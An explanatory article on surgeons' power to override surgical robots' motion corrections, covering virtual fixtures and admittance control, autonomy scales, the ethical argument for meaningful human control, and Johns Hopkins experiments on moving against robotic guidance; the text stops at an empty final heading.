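# Human override of robotic corrections in surgical robots

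## Robotic corrections in surgery and what it means to override one

Surgical robots hold and move instruments during operations, and some of them correct the surgeon's movements. For example, before a surgeon cuts away tissue near an artery, the team may outline the artery on a scan, with a margin around it, and the robot's software turns the outline into a boundary. The instrument follows the surgeon's hand freely on the permitted side. If the surgeon pushes the tip across the boundary, the handle pushes back, and it pushes harder the further the tip goes.

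Usually the surgeon will welcome this. But if the artery has shifted since the scan, or a vessel on the far side has started to bleed, the surgeon may have a good reason to go where the boundary blocks the instrument. *Real-time active constraint generation and enforcement for surgical tools* distinguishes static constraints, which are boundaries that don't account for soft tissue deforming, from dynamic ones, which the software reshapes as the tissue changes. Even a dynamic constraint can only follow changes that the robot's sensors detect.

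A robotic correction is a change that the robot makes to a movement the surgeon has commanded, by resisting, redirecting or blocking it. In an override, the surgeon makes the robot follow the surgeon's own command instead of the correction. The robot's correction is first-level control, and the surgeon's power to overrule it is second-level control. In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) made the ethical case for giving surgeons this power. How a surgeon physically overrides a correction depends on how the surgeon and the robot share the instrument.

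### Sharing the tool

In teleoperated systems such as the da Vinci, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of hand controllers, and robotic arms at the operating table reproduce the movements inside the patient. In other systems, the surgeon and the robot hold the same instrument, as with the Steady-Hand Robot that engineers at Johns Hopkins University designed for microsurgery. Some dental implant robots also work this way. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* describes how the dentist grips the handpiece while the robotic arm limits where it can go.

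In *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007) compared robots whose tool the surgeon holds directly with teleoperated ones. Holding the tool directly is more intuitive, and the robot's stiff, slow-moving arm steadies the surgeon's hand. Teleoperation lets the surgeon work at a distance and easily scale both movement and force, but the surgeon's sense of touching the tissue is only as good as the system's feedback.

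A console separates the surgeon's hand from the tool, which affects whether the surgeon can feel a correction. If surgeon and robot hold the same instrument and it stops, the surgeon's hand stops too, so the surgeon knows at once. At a console, the tool can stop while the hand keeps moving. *A Force-Feedback Methodology for Teleoperated Suturing Task in Robotic-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* describes a controller that can respond in two ways when the surgeon steers towards a restricted region. It can push on the surgeon's hand through the hand controller, or it can cancel the command so that the tool doesn't follow the hand. In the second case, the surgeon may have to work out from the video image that a correction has happened, which makes it harder to override.

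Engineers also have to choose where in a teleoperated system to put the barrier. Abbott and colleagues found that a barrier on the tool's side copes best with disturbances that act on the tool, while one on the hand controller's side copes best with user commands to move into the forbidden region. The override problem arises because a slip and a considered decision can produce the same push on the handle, and a barrier on the hand controller's side works against both.

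### Virtual fixtures

These guides and barriers are usually called virtual fixtures, or active constraints. A virtual fixture is software that shapes how a robot-held tool can move. Abbott and colleagues compare it to a ruler, which lets a person draw a line faster and straighter than freehand. Unlike a ruler, a virtual fixture can take any shape, and an engineer can adjust how firmly it constrains the tool.

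A guidance fixture steers the tool along a chosen path or surface, such as the planned line of a cut. A forbidden-region fixture keeps the tool out of a marked region and has no effect anywhere else. *A Systematic Review on Haptic Feedback in Medical Robotics* lists bone drilling, eye microsurgery and steering catheters through blood vessels among the uses of such "virtual rails".

Fixtures also differ in strictness. A hard fixture allows little or no deviation, while a soft fixture lets the surgeon leave the path against some resistance. Strictness matters when the registration (the matching of the scan or plan to the patient's anatomy) is wrong. If it is off by two millimetres, the fixture is too, and a hard fixture leaves the surgeon little or no room to correct the error. Abbott and colleagues suggest that designers may need to leave users enough control to compensate for such inaccuracies.

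### Pushing back and withholding motion

There are two basic ways to enforce a fixture, and they treat a determined surgeon quite differently.

An impedance-type robot has motors that produce forces and joints loose enough for a person to move by hand. Its barrier behaves like a spring with some damping. Leaving the damping aside, the force on the hand is

F = kx

where x is how far the tool has gone past the boundary and k is the stiffness of the spring. With a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, to take an invented figure, a tool 1 mm past the boundary meets 2 newtons of resistance and a tool 5 mm past it meets 10. The tool has to cross the boundary slightly before any force arises at all. Engineers cannot simply raise k until the wall is solid, because high gains can make the system unstable. The spring also stores energy, which it may release as a movement that nobody wanted.

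An admittance-type robot has stiff, heavily geared joints that a hand cannot move directly. A sensor measures the surgeon's force, and the controller converts it into a velocity:

v = K<sub>a</sub>f

Here f is the force, v is the velocity of the tool and K<sub>a</sub> is the gain that relates them. If the surgeon does not push, the tool does not move. To build a guidance fixture, the controller splits the force into a part along the preferred direction and a part across it, and then shrinks the part across. In simplified form:

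v = k<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>along</sub> + c f<sub>across</sub>)

The number c lies between 0 and 1. At c = 1 there is no guidance. At c = 0.1 the surgeon can leave the path, but has to push ten times as hard to move away from it as to move along it at the same speed. At c = 0 the fixture is hard, and no amount of sideways force produces sideways movement. The controller applies the same rule at the edge of a forbidden region, removing any motion into the region but allowing motion out of it.

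A spring-like barrier has a crude built-in override, since the surgeon can push further into it by pressing harder, up to the limit of what the motors can resist. An admittance barrier with c = 0 has no such override, so designers have to add one. Abbott and colleagues accept that a user may want to move past a forbidden-region fixture on purpose, but they doubt whether an admittance-type barrier that permits this should still be called a barrier. They leave open the possibility that an adaptive gain could allow some penetration while keeping the barrier effective. Their doubt is fair, because whatever makes a barrier easier to cross deliberately may also make it easier to cross by mistake, unless the override depends on something other than a harder push.

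### Aids that serve the surgeon's intention

Some changes that a robot makes to a surgeon's hand movements are not corrections in this sense. Motion scaling turns a large hand movement into a small instrument movement, and tremor filtering removes involuntary shake. Both help the instrument do what the surgeon intended, so there is normally nothing to override. Both are also common. *SAGES tool for assessing robotic surgery systems (STARSS)* (Cha, Fuller and colleagues, 2025) compared nine robots for soft-tissue surgery and recorded tremor reduction in eight and motion scaling in seven, with no information for the rest.

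*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between passive support and active guidance. In passive support, such as teleoperation or tremor filtering, the surgeon keeps a free range of motion and the robot does not grossly interfere with the intended path. Active guidance, such as a motion constraint, influences what the surgeon physically does.

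Whether a robotic correction serves or opposes the surgeon's intention depends on the situation as much as on the device. A guidance fixture serves that intention when it returns a wandering hand to the planned cut. If the surgeon decides that the plan is wrong and tries to leave it, the same fixture with the same settings works against them.

### Override, stop and approval

Surgeons have several other powers over a robot that are easy to confuse with an override. An emergency stop prevents a harmful movement by halting the robot, but it does not carry out the movement the surgeon wanted. In the artery example, pressing the stop button leaves the instrument motionless and the vessel still bleeding. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (2026) lists emergency stop and override as separate parts of the surgeon's ultimate authority.

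Switching the robot off ends both the correction and the assistance. A surgeon at a console also can no longer move the instrument and has to continue by hand or with other equipment. An override in the strict sense leaves the robot working and changes only whether the surgeon's command or the robot's takes priority.

*Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a future system for operating inside blood vessels that would propose a plan for part of the procedure, wait for the clinician to review and approve it, and then carry it out under close supervision. With a remote expert in charge, the system would also pause if it detected a fault. Neither feature is an override, which is for cases where the surgeon disagrees with what the robot is doing and the robot has detected no fault. The clinician approves the plan before the robot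 moves, and so before any problem arises during execution, while the pause happens only if the system detects a fault.

*The robotic PIANO*, a review from October 2026, asks developers to declare the override rights for each automated function, and lists these rights separately from the handover plan and the failure modes. This seems the right way to describe a robot, because a general assurance that the surgeon "remains in control" could refer to any of these rights.

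### Where corrections sit on the autonomy scale

The field mainly measures how much a robot does by itself on a six-level scale, which Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Medical robotics* by analogy with the levels for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Follows commands, with or without motion scaling | Controls the robot continuously |
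| 1: robot assistance | Gives mechanical guidance or assistance, for instance through virtual fixtures | Controls the robot continuously |
| 2: task autonomy | Performs a specific task, such as a running suture | Starts the task, monitors it and intervenes as needed |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Generates strategies and can perform a task without close oversight | Selects or approves a strategy |
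| 4: high autonomy | Makes medical decisions and operates | Supervises, as a senior surgeon supervises a trainee |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs an entire operation | Is not needed |

Virtual fixtures are the scale's example of level 1, so the corrections described here belong near the bottom. This placement can mislead, because the scale measures how much of the work the surgeon hands over, not whether the surgeon can override the robot. A level 1 robot with a hard barrier can block a surgeon's movement, while a level 2 robot that sews by itself may yield as soon as the surgeon intervenes.

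The 2017 proposal also says that at levels 1 to 4 the robot is essentially doing what the physician commands. For a forbidden-region fixture, this is true only if the boundary the surgeon accepted beforehand counts as part of the command. On that reading, a correction enforces the surgeon's earlier decision over the present one, and an override lets the surgeon change that earlier decision.

Sources number the levels differently. On the 2017 scale, plain teleoperation is level 0. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without robotic equipment and put teleoperation at level 1. *Palpation sensing for robotic-assisted surgery* uses their numbering. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, also put teleoperation at level 1, but they rate robots that mill bone to a validated plan at level 4, while Lee and colleagues put a robot of that kind, the TSolution One, at level 3.

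The best available count comes from Lee and colleagues, who searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023. They screened 37,981 records and identified 49 robots. Of these, 42 (86%) were at autonomy level 1, four (8%) at level 2 and three (6%) at level 3. None reached level 4 or 5.

Level 1 in this count includes both robots that only relay and smooth the surgeon's movements and robots that constrain those movements, so the 86% does not show how many robots can correct a surgeon. Some robots outside level 1 also make corrections. The count places the TMINI, a handheld robotic tool for knee surgery, at level 2, and its maker advertises that it "automatically compensates for surgeon hand movement". Mako, a bone-cutting robot that enforces boundaries, is a better-known example of a machine that constrains a tool in the surgeon's hand.

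The ratings also involve judgement. Cha and colleagues rated all nine of the soft-tissue robots in their comparison at level 1, including the Senhance system, which Lee and colleagues had rated at level 2. The comparison by Cha and colleagues is more recent but far smaller, and does not replace the full count. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still uses the figures for 2015 to 2023.

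## The 2019 argument that surgeons must be able to override corrections

Before 2019, most ethical writing about autonomy in surgical robots dealt with machines that nobody had built. Ficuciello and colleagues wanted to start from robots that already existed or soon would. They worked out what control surgeons should have at levels 0 to 3 of the autonomy scale and left out levels 4 and 5, because any ethical analysis of those levels would be speculation.

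Gumbs and colleagues disagree that level 4 is far off. One of their examples is laser eye surgery. The surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the laser, and the lasers then cut the flap and remove tissue in a programmed sequence. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because the 2017 scale reserves level 4 for robots that make medical decisions, and the lasers carry out decisions the surgeon has already made.

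### The argument step by step

Ficuciello and colleagues begin with a remark from the editorial that proposed the scale. Yang and colleagues wrote there that at levels 1 to 4 the physician is "still in control to a significant extent". In the editorial this describes how such robots work. Ficuciello and colleagues treat it as a requirement that designers and surgeons have to meet, so they need a reason for it, and the reason they give is responsibility. As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

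1. A robot has no moral duties, and nobody can sensibly praise, blame or punish it.
2. The duty to oversee the robot and prevent harm therefore falls on people, and during an operation much of it falls on the surgeon.
3. To carry out this duty the surgeon needs meaningful human control, which means enough information, time and power over the robot's actions to remain responsible for them.
4. A level 1 robot can change the path of an instrument against the surgeon's conscious intention.
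5. A surgeon who cannot overrule such a change does not have meaningful control over it.
6. So the surgeon must have the option to override the robot's corrections.

Few people would claim that today's surgical robots are moral agents. Ficuciello and colleagues want doctors, other staff, hospitals, insurers, engineers and manufacturers to share the duties according to their competence and role, rather than leave them all to the surgeon.

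The override gives the surgeon second-level control over the robot's first-level corrections. A correction stands unless the surgeon overrides it. Requiring the surgeon to approve each correction beforehand would defeat the purpose of a virtual fixture.

The argument depends most on step 5, which gets the least support. Ficuciello and colleagues introduce the override requirement with the word "clearly" and go straight on to the conditions for using it. Tamburrini, the second author, returned to the subject two years later in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021), a chapter mainly about AI in courtrooms. It restates the requirement in similar words, again without a separate defence.

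The artery example suggests a possible defence. If the surgeon can see that the artery has moved since the scan and the robot still blocks the instrument, the person best placed to prevent the harm cannot do so. It is odd to give someone a duty to prevent harm while denying them the means to carry it out.

### Enough time and enough information

To override a correction, the surgeon must have enough time and information to reach a considered judgement and then give the command. Ficuciello and colleagues borrow the word "meaningful" from the debate over autonomous weapons to rule out arrangements where a person nominally supervises a machine but can only approve what it does.

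To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a misplaced guidance fixture steers the tool towards a nerve 3 mm away at 5 mm per second. The time available is the distance divided by the speed:

t = d / v = 3 mm ÷ 5 mm/s = 0.6 s

In those 0.6 seconds the surgeon has to notice that the tool is going the wrong way, decide that the correction is wrong, and act. The robot also needs a moment to respond. If noticing takes 0.3 seconds and deciding takes another 0.4, the tool reaches the nerve before the surgeon has done anything. A better override pedal would not help much, because it only lets the surgeon act faster once they have decided.

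At 1 mm per second, the surgeon would have 3 seconds. Designers can therefore give surgeons more time by limiting how fast a correction may move the tool near a delicate structure, or by signaling the correction before it starts. On an admittance-type robot, which moves only while someone pushes, the surgeon could also stop the tool by letting go of the handle, then decide whether an override is wise.

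A correction that only blocks the tool usually gives the surgeon more time to think than one that redirects it, because the tool stays where it is. The patient's condition limits that time, which may be short if a vessel is bleeding on the far side of the boundary.

Ficuciello and colleagues don't list the information a surgeon needs. At a minimum, the surgeon would seem to need to know that a correction is under way, which boundary or path is causing it, and how well that boundary matches the patient's anatomy. Resistance at the handle is not enough by itself, since a misplaced boundary can feel the same as a well-placed one.

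### Boundaries generated by machine learning

How much the surgeon has to check depends partly on who or what set the boundary. In simpler systems, the surgeon marks the safe and forbidden regions. Engineers have also worked on software that places virtual fixtures automatically, adapts them during the operation, or learns them from expert surgeons.

A surgeon who has outlined an artery knows where the boundary runs and what it is for, and mainly needs to check whether the registration is accurate and whether the tissue has moved since the scan. With a learned boundary, the surgeon must also check whether the software found the right structure, because a model that is accurate for most patients may still make a mistake with this one. Ficuciello and colleagues therefore want surgeons to assess learned boundaries more thoroughly, for instance by checking them more often.

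The errors may also be hard to anticipate. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a learning system can do very well in most cases and then make a mistake that no competent person would make. They cite a neural network that correctly recognised a school bus, but took it for an ostrich after researchers changed the image in ways that people couldn't see. Recognising a deliberately altered image is very different from surgery. Even so, surgeons who have learned what mistakes to expect from trainees may not know what to expect from the software.

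A surgeon who keeps checking the boundary has less attention left for the tissue. Some of this checking could happen before the tool moves. Ficuciello and colleagues note that systems that generate their own fixtures already reach level 3 to a limited extent, and at level 3 the surgeon approves the robot's strategy before the robot carries it out. The surgeon would therefore inspect a generated boundary on the screen and accept or reject it, and could still override an accepted boundary later.

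### How the duty changes at other levels

At level 0, ordinary teleoperation meets the requirement by design because the surgeon can see whether motion scaling and tremor filtering produce the intended movement and compensate if they don't.

Lee and colleagues classify tremor filtering as level 1. Under their numbering, a rule that every level 1 robot needs an override would also cover robots that never oppose the surgeon, which the 2019 argument does not justify. Basing the requirement on the kind of correction is safer than basing it on the level number.

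At level 2, the surgeon has to be ready to override the robot promptly while it performs its task. How closely the surgeon must watch depends on the tissue. Bone keeps its shape, so a robot that mills it, such as ROBODOC, can work from precise measurements. Soft tissue moves with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon supervising an experimental robot like STAR as it sews intestine has to look more often and judge whether the robot has adapted properly to unpredicted changes.

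To approve a strategy competently at level 3, a surgeon has to understand why the robot proposes it, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that robots may need modules that explain their proposals. Robots currently learn strategies from human surgeons' examples. If future robots learn increasingly from other robots' strategies and patient outcomes, surgeons may find their proposals harder to follow.

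Two robots at the same level of autonomy can need quite different supervision, so Ficuciello and colleagues propose grading the surgeon's duties within each level by what the robot does, where in the body it does it, and how it determines its actions.

### What to tell patients, and whom to blame

Ficuciello and colleagues argue that informed consent for more autonomous robots may have to cover the surgeon's power to override them. They think this is especially important when a robot is new and nobody has reliable statistics on its behaviour. They also want patients to learn how the robot's results compare with those of conventional surgery. A surgeon who can't answer a patient's technical questions can bring in the robot's engineer.

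Patients seem to want this kind of information. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery. Just over half (56%) were quite or extremely willing to have a semi-autonomous robot take part in an operation. Only 14% were that willing if the robot controlled decisions that could leave them disabled, and nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over every part of the process. One woman independently raised the time condition when she worried about a glitch that might make it "too late for the surgeon to correct". The interviews concerned hypothetical robots, and fewer than one in ten of the people approached took part, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

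Many patients misunderstand what surgical robots do. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, more than two-thirds of respondents believed that the robot could perform most or all of the operation. Some may have meant only that it could give physical help, since the question didn't separate help from independent decisions. The study recommends that surgeons explain what the system does and doesn't do, and who remains in control. For a robot that corrects the surgeon, an honest explanation would have to include whether the surgeon will realistically have time to overrule it. It would be misleading to tell patients that the surgeon can always override the robot when describing the tool that reaches the nerve in 0.6 seconds.

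The same facts also affect who is to blame after an injury. Ficuciello and colleagues hold that a surgeon may be responsible for harm caused by a robot acting autonomously if the surgeon failed to exercise control properly and more careful control might have averted the harm. Surgeons can defend themselves by showing that they did what the duty required, and the blame may then pass to others, such as the manufacturer. In the nerve example, no amount of care would have prevented the injury once the tool started to move, so by this test the surgeon is not to blame for failing to override, but might still be to blame for not checking the fixture beforehand.

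In practice, the person nominally in charge may get the blame. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The vehicle's automated system did not brake in time and the operator did not intervene. The court found only the operator liable, although US transport safety investigators named the company's weak safety culture as a key cause.

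TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* raises a similar worry about drivers. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for a machine's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Tesla may hold the driver responsible at all times, but a driver on autopilot may be unable to react quickly enough in a sudden emergency. An override on a surgical robot could put a surgeon in the same position. It is hard to blame a surgeon who has no override for letting a correction continue, but a surgeon who has one may be blamed even if they could not have used it in time.

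### When control conflicts with the patient's benefit

Ficuciello and colleagues see a strong case for more robot autonomy in microsurgery, where surgeons join tiny vessels and nerves under magnification, at the limit of what a human hand can do. Few surgeons have the skill, while an ageing population and conditions such as diabetes are increasing the demand. After removing a rectal tumour through the anus, for example, surgeons often leave the wound open because it is hard to sew in a narrow space. Leaving it open carries a small risk of abscess and infection. A robot that helped less expert surgeons with such work could benefit many patients.

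If only highly experienced microsurgeons can judge the robot's work, requiring meaningful control keeps the robot away from the surgeons it would help most. Ficuciello and colleagues raise this problem for robots that sew vessels by themselves. It applies to corrections too, because a surgeon who needs a fixture to stay on the right path may be the least likely to notice that the path is wrong.

Ficuciello and colleagues leave open whether training could close this gap, but either way they want it to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own contrary evidence. Resisting this tendency may be hard for a less expert surgeon, whose judgement is worse than the robot's most of the time.

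If a robot fails at a task that a surgeon could also do by hand, the surgeon can take over. But in microsurgery, if the robot works more precisely than any hand can, a surgeon who overrides it gains control of the tool but may not be able to finish the movement safely.

The requirement is hardest to defend in emergencies. A robot may eventually plan and act faster than a surgeon can consider a proposal, and waiting for approval could then harm the patient. Ficuciello and colleagues consider letting the robot start by default, giving the surgeon only a brief period to veto it. They also ask whether the surgeon should sometimes have no veto. Their example is severe bleeding from an aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of a blood vessel, where a robot working inside the vessel might stabilise the patient sooner than a person could.

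Ficuciello and colleagues call this arrangement "restricted unconditional autonomy" and place it between levels 3 and 4. It is unconditional because the robot chooses and carries out a strategy without human permission, and restricted because it covers only a limited subtask of the operation. No robot had reached this level in 2019, and the proposal was tentative. They suggest that comparisons of robot and human performance could justify it in future, but add that some new procedures may have no human performance to compare with.

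Two of the five 2019 authors returned to the subject with a new colleague in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024). They again describe the surgeon's duties level by level and grade them by what the robot does, where and how. The main change is in the treatment of emergencies, which came up near the end of the 2019 paper among questions it called more speculative. The 2024 chapter treats emergency surgery and microsurgery as drivers of greater robot autonomy and acknowledges that in both, meaningful control may conflict with the patient's benefit, which makes the conflict harder to dismiss as a remote exception.

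### Does responsibility require an override of every correction?

There seems to be no published reply specifically to the override requirement. Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues (2025), in *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery*, reviewed 66 publications from 2000 to 2022 and found that responsibility and control was one of seven main themes. They had planned to select publications by autonomy level, but this proved difficult because many authors referred only loosely to specific technical features. Writers who treat those features loosely can easily miss an argument that depends on the difference between filtering a tremor and blocking a movement.

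The argument's most contestable claim is that a surgeon who can't overrule a correction lacks meaningful control over it. One objection is that people can exercise control in advance. Someone who gives a friend their car keys before a party, and asks not to get them back until morning, is still in control when the friend refuses at midnight. Similarly, a surgeon who draws a boundary around an artery, checks it and chooses a hard fixture has made a decision and can answer for it. The objection is weaker if the facts change afterwards, because being able to answer for the decision doesn't help a patient whose artery has moved.

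Another objection is that someone other than the surgeon could be responsible. The argument starts from the claim that robots can't bear responsibility, but this shows only that some person must. If a manufacturer builds a boundary that no surgeon can cross and accepts liability for it, the manufacturer can be held to account. Abbink and colleagues, who include Amoroso, say in general terms that relaxing human control does not necessarily lead to gaps in responsibility, and that more independent machines can be safer. Amoroso's involvement means that this criticism does not come entirely from outside.

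In their chapter, Amoroso and Tamburrini give human control several roles, including preventing or remedying a machine's errors and making sure that someone is accountable for harm. The manufacturer's liability can provide accountability after an injury, but it doesn't give anyone at the operating table a way to prevent one. So the better reason for an override, which these objections don't refute, is that the surgeon may be able to catch the robot's mistakes. Experiments are needed to determine whether surgeons do so reliably.

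An override also lets surgeons make mistakes that the robot would have prevented. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot makes 1,000 corrections, of which 990 are right and 10 are wrong. Surgeons override 8 of the wrong ones but also 20 of the right ones, so the override prevents 8 errors and introduces 20. It might still be worthwhile if the robot's errors would have been fatal and the surgeons' were trivial, but nobody could know that without measuring both kinds of error. Ficuciello and colleagues warn about surgeons who trust the robot too much but say much less about those who trust it too little.

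The 2019 argument also makes an exception for emergencies. If patient benefit can justify removing the surgeon's veto over a robot treating an aneurysm, then the override is a strong default and not an absolute requirement. Someone could in principle defend a hard boundary around an artery on the same grounds, by showing that surgeons who override it injure more patients than the boundary does.

The case for an override is therefore strongest when the surgeon can see something that the robot's plan or sensors have missed and has time to act on it. This applies to many boundaries based on a scan, because shifting tissue and registration errors occur in ordinary operations. The case is weaker for corrections that end before anyone can judge them, and designers would do better to slow these down or make them reliable enough that the manufacturer is willing to take responsibility for them.

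## Johns Hopkins experiments on moving against a robot's guidance

Seventeen years before Ficuciello and colleagues argued for an override, engineers at Johns Hopkins University tested how well people could move against a robot's guidance. Marayong, Bettini and Okamura (2002), in *Effect of virtual fixture compliance on human-machine cooperative manipulation*, had people trace a curve with the Steady-Hand Robot, and then leave the curve while the robot was still guiding them along it. They varied the strength of the guidance and recorded time and error. Okamura and Chang (2003) summarised the set-up and results in *Haptics for Human-Machine Interaction at The Johns Hopkins University*.

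These experiments measured a trade-off that designers of virtual fixtures still face. The more firmly the guidance holds the tool on the path, the harder it is to move the tool off it.

### How the robot weakens a sideways push

The Steady-Hand Robot is an admittance-type robot, so its tool moves only when the user pushes. A sensor between the tool and the robot measures the push, as *Development and Application of a New Steady-Hand Manipulator for Retinal Surgery* (Mitchell, Koo and colleagues, 2007) explains for a later version built for eye surgery. The guidance in the experiments relied on computer vision. *Vision-assisted control for manipulation using virtual fixtures* (Bettini, Marayong and colleagues, 2004) describes a system of this kind for work at scales from millimetres down to micrometres.

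As the tool moves, the controller keeps working out a preferred direction from the tool's position relative to the path. It then applies the guidance rule from the first section:

v = k<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>along</sub> + c f<sub>across</sub>)

The Hopkins group calls c the admittance ratio because it is the gain across the path divided by the gain along it. The ratio ranges from 0 (complete, or hard, guidance) to 1 (no guidance).

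Suppose the user pushes with 3 newtons along the path and 4 newtons across it, and the gain is 2 mm/s per newton. The tool moves along the path at 2 × 3 = 6 mm/s, whatever the ratio c, and sideways at 2 × c × 4 = 8c mm/s.

| Admittance ratio | Speed along the path | Speed across the path | Angle between the tool's movement and the path | Time to get 10 mm away from the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
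| 1 | 6 mm/s | 8 mm/s | 53° | 1.25 s |
| 0.5 | 6 mm/s | 4 mm/s | 34° | 2.5 s |
| 0 | 6 mm/s | 0 mm/s | 0° | Never |

The user pushes at 53° to the path in all three cases, but the tool moves in the direction of the push only when the ratio is 1. At a ratio of 0.5, the user can restore the full sideways speed by pushing across the path with 8 newtons instead of 4.

The user overrides the guidance by pushing sideways longer or harder. There is no override button or pedal. Griffiths and Gillespie's *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface* describes a similar arrangement for motorised manual controls, where the user feels what the automation is doing and either goes along with it or overrides it.

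Lowering the ratio c reduces stray movement but also slows deliberate departures. For a given sideways push, the distance the tool strays in a second is proportional to c, while the time needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/c. At a ratio of 0.6, stray movement falls by 40% and a departure takes 1.7 times as long. At 0.3 the figures are 70% and 3.3 times, and at 0.1 they are 90% and 10 times. Close to hard guidance, even a small further reduction in stray movement makes departures much slower unless the user pushes harder.

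### Three tasks on a sine curve

The path was a 0.39 mm thick sine curve on a horizontal surface, with an amplitude of 35 mm and a wavelength of 70 mm. In the path-following task, people traced it from one end to the other.

For the other two tasks, the group added a circle with a radius of 10 mm, centred on the midpoint of the curve. In off-path targeting, people had to reach a target on the edge of the circle and then return to the curve. In avoidance, they had to go around the edge of the circle. In both tasks, the robot kept guiding them along the original curve.

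Abbott and colleagues, including Marayong and Okamura, later wrote that these off-path tasks represent cases where the fixture is in the wrong place and the user wants to override it. The targeting task resembles a surgeon reaching for a bleeding vessel just off the planned path, and the avoidance task resembles steering around a structure that has shifted onto that path.

Five people did the path-following task at eleven ratios, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Eight people did all three tasks at ratios of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Everyone repeated each task three times at each setting, with instructions to give speed and accuracy equal weight.

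The group measured error as deviation from the target curve. In the targeting task, they timed how long people took to return to the curve after leaving it. In the avoidance task, they measured only time, so the results don't show whether strong guidance pulled people into the circle they were supposed to avoid. For a surgeon steering around an artery, hitting it would matter more than a delay.

### What guidance gained and what leaving it cost

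The eight-person experiment gave these results:

| Task | Error as guidance became stronger | Time as guidance became stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Following the path | Fell, except between ratios of 0.3 and 0 | No significant improvement |
| Reaching a target off the path | No significant difference | Rose, with no significant difference between ratios of 1 and 0.6 |
| Avoiding the circle | Not measured | Rose |

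The most reliable result for path following is that guidance improved accuracy. In the five-person experiment, people also got steadily faster as the ratio fell, but the eight-person experiment did not confirm this. Abbott and colleagues also report that guidance made people more accurate but not significantly faster. Guidance did not force people to trade off speed against accuracy either, since nobody got worse on both measures when it became stronger.

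The exception in the top row of the table may matter most for overrides. Complete guidance gave the best overall performance at path following, but lowering the ratio from 0.3 to 0 did not reliably reduce error, and it removes the user's ability to leave the path. If this holds up in surgery, a designer could leave the surgeon some freedom without losing much accuracy. However, eight people are too few to rule out a small loss of accuracy, which may matter near a nerve.

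People clearly took longer off the path, but it is less clear that they made more errors. Abbott and colleagues say that error increased "slightly" with stronger guidance. Okamura and Chang found no significant difference between the guidance levels, although they also conclude that less guidance generally reduces both time and error in reaching a target. The two accounts are compatible if error rose by too little for a test on eight people to detect. Okamura and Chang's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size in seconds or millimetres, so a designer can't learn from it whether leaving the path added half a second or ten.

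It is also odd that the off-path tasks included a ratio of 0, since the control law produces no sideways movement at that setting. Abbott and colleagues show the tool's movements in these tasks at three levels of guidance. They call a fixture "hard" if it lets through none or almost none of the sideways force, so the strongest setting in the off-path tasks may have let a little through.

### Choosing a ratio

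Marayong and colleagues developed an algorithm that chooses the strength of guidance based on how much a task needs accuracy over speed and constraint over freedom. Okamura and Chang recommend a ratio of about 0.6 for general operation when error and time are weighted equally, and advise tuning it to the task.

This is not a recommendation for the operating room, where Okamura and Chang say reducing error matters more than saving time. That favours a lower ratio as long as the surgeon stays on the path. But they also advise weaker guidance for tasks that require working around objects or reaching targets off the path, and a surgeon may need to follow the path and leave it within the same minute.

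Tuning works if somebody knows in advance which movements are coming. A surgeon who expects to leave the path at a certain point can ask for weaker guidance there. A misplaced fixture is harder to plan for, because presumably nobody knows about the error in advance. With a fixed ratio, the surgeon meets the same resistance whether the fixture is right or wrong. Later designs that yield only under certain conditions are meant to avoid this problem.

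### Is a region that admits the user still forbidden?

A guidance fixture can still be useful if it lets the user leave the path. Abbott and colleagues doubted that a forbidden region on a Steady-Hand-type robot would be useful if it let the user enter.

Under this control law, a boundary around an artery can stop a brief slip but only delays a sustained push, including one from a surgeon who has mistaken the artery for something else. Suppose the software applies a ratio of 0.3 to any movement into the protected region, which includes a 2 mm margin around the artery. With the same gain as before and a push of 4 newtons, the tool enters at 2 × 0.3 × 4 = 2.4 mm/s. A half-second slip takes it 1.2 mm into the margin, short of the artery, but a push lasting a full second is enough to reach it. Surgeons can usually correct a small deviation from a planned path, but even a small cut in an artery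 is an injury.

A wider margin would give the surgeon more time to notice the mistake, but it would also put more tissue off limits, giving the surgeon more reasons to cross the boundary.

Abbott and colleagues raised this doubt about robots whose tool the user holds directly. For teleoperated robots, they describe forbidden regions that weaken the tool's movement into them but still let the user enter. How far the tool moves into the region depends on the gains the engineers choose.

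They also adapted the guidance law for teleoperation. A virtual point moves according to the law, the tool follows this point, and the hand controller follows the tool. In a test on a pair of small haptic devices (motorised arms that can push back on the hand), the guidance drew the tool towards a chosen plane, but the user could still move the tool anywhere. Another benefit, Okamura and Chang point out, is that the operator can switch the guidance off and return to ordinary teleoperation on the same hardware. This is an override in the strict sense, but a blunt one, because the surgeon loses the guidance for every movement, not just the disputed one.

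### What the participants already knew

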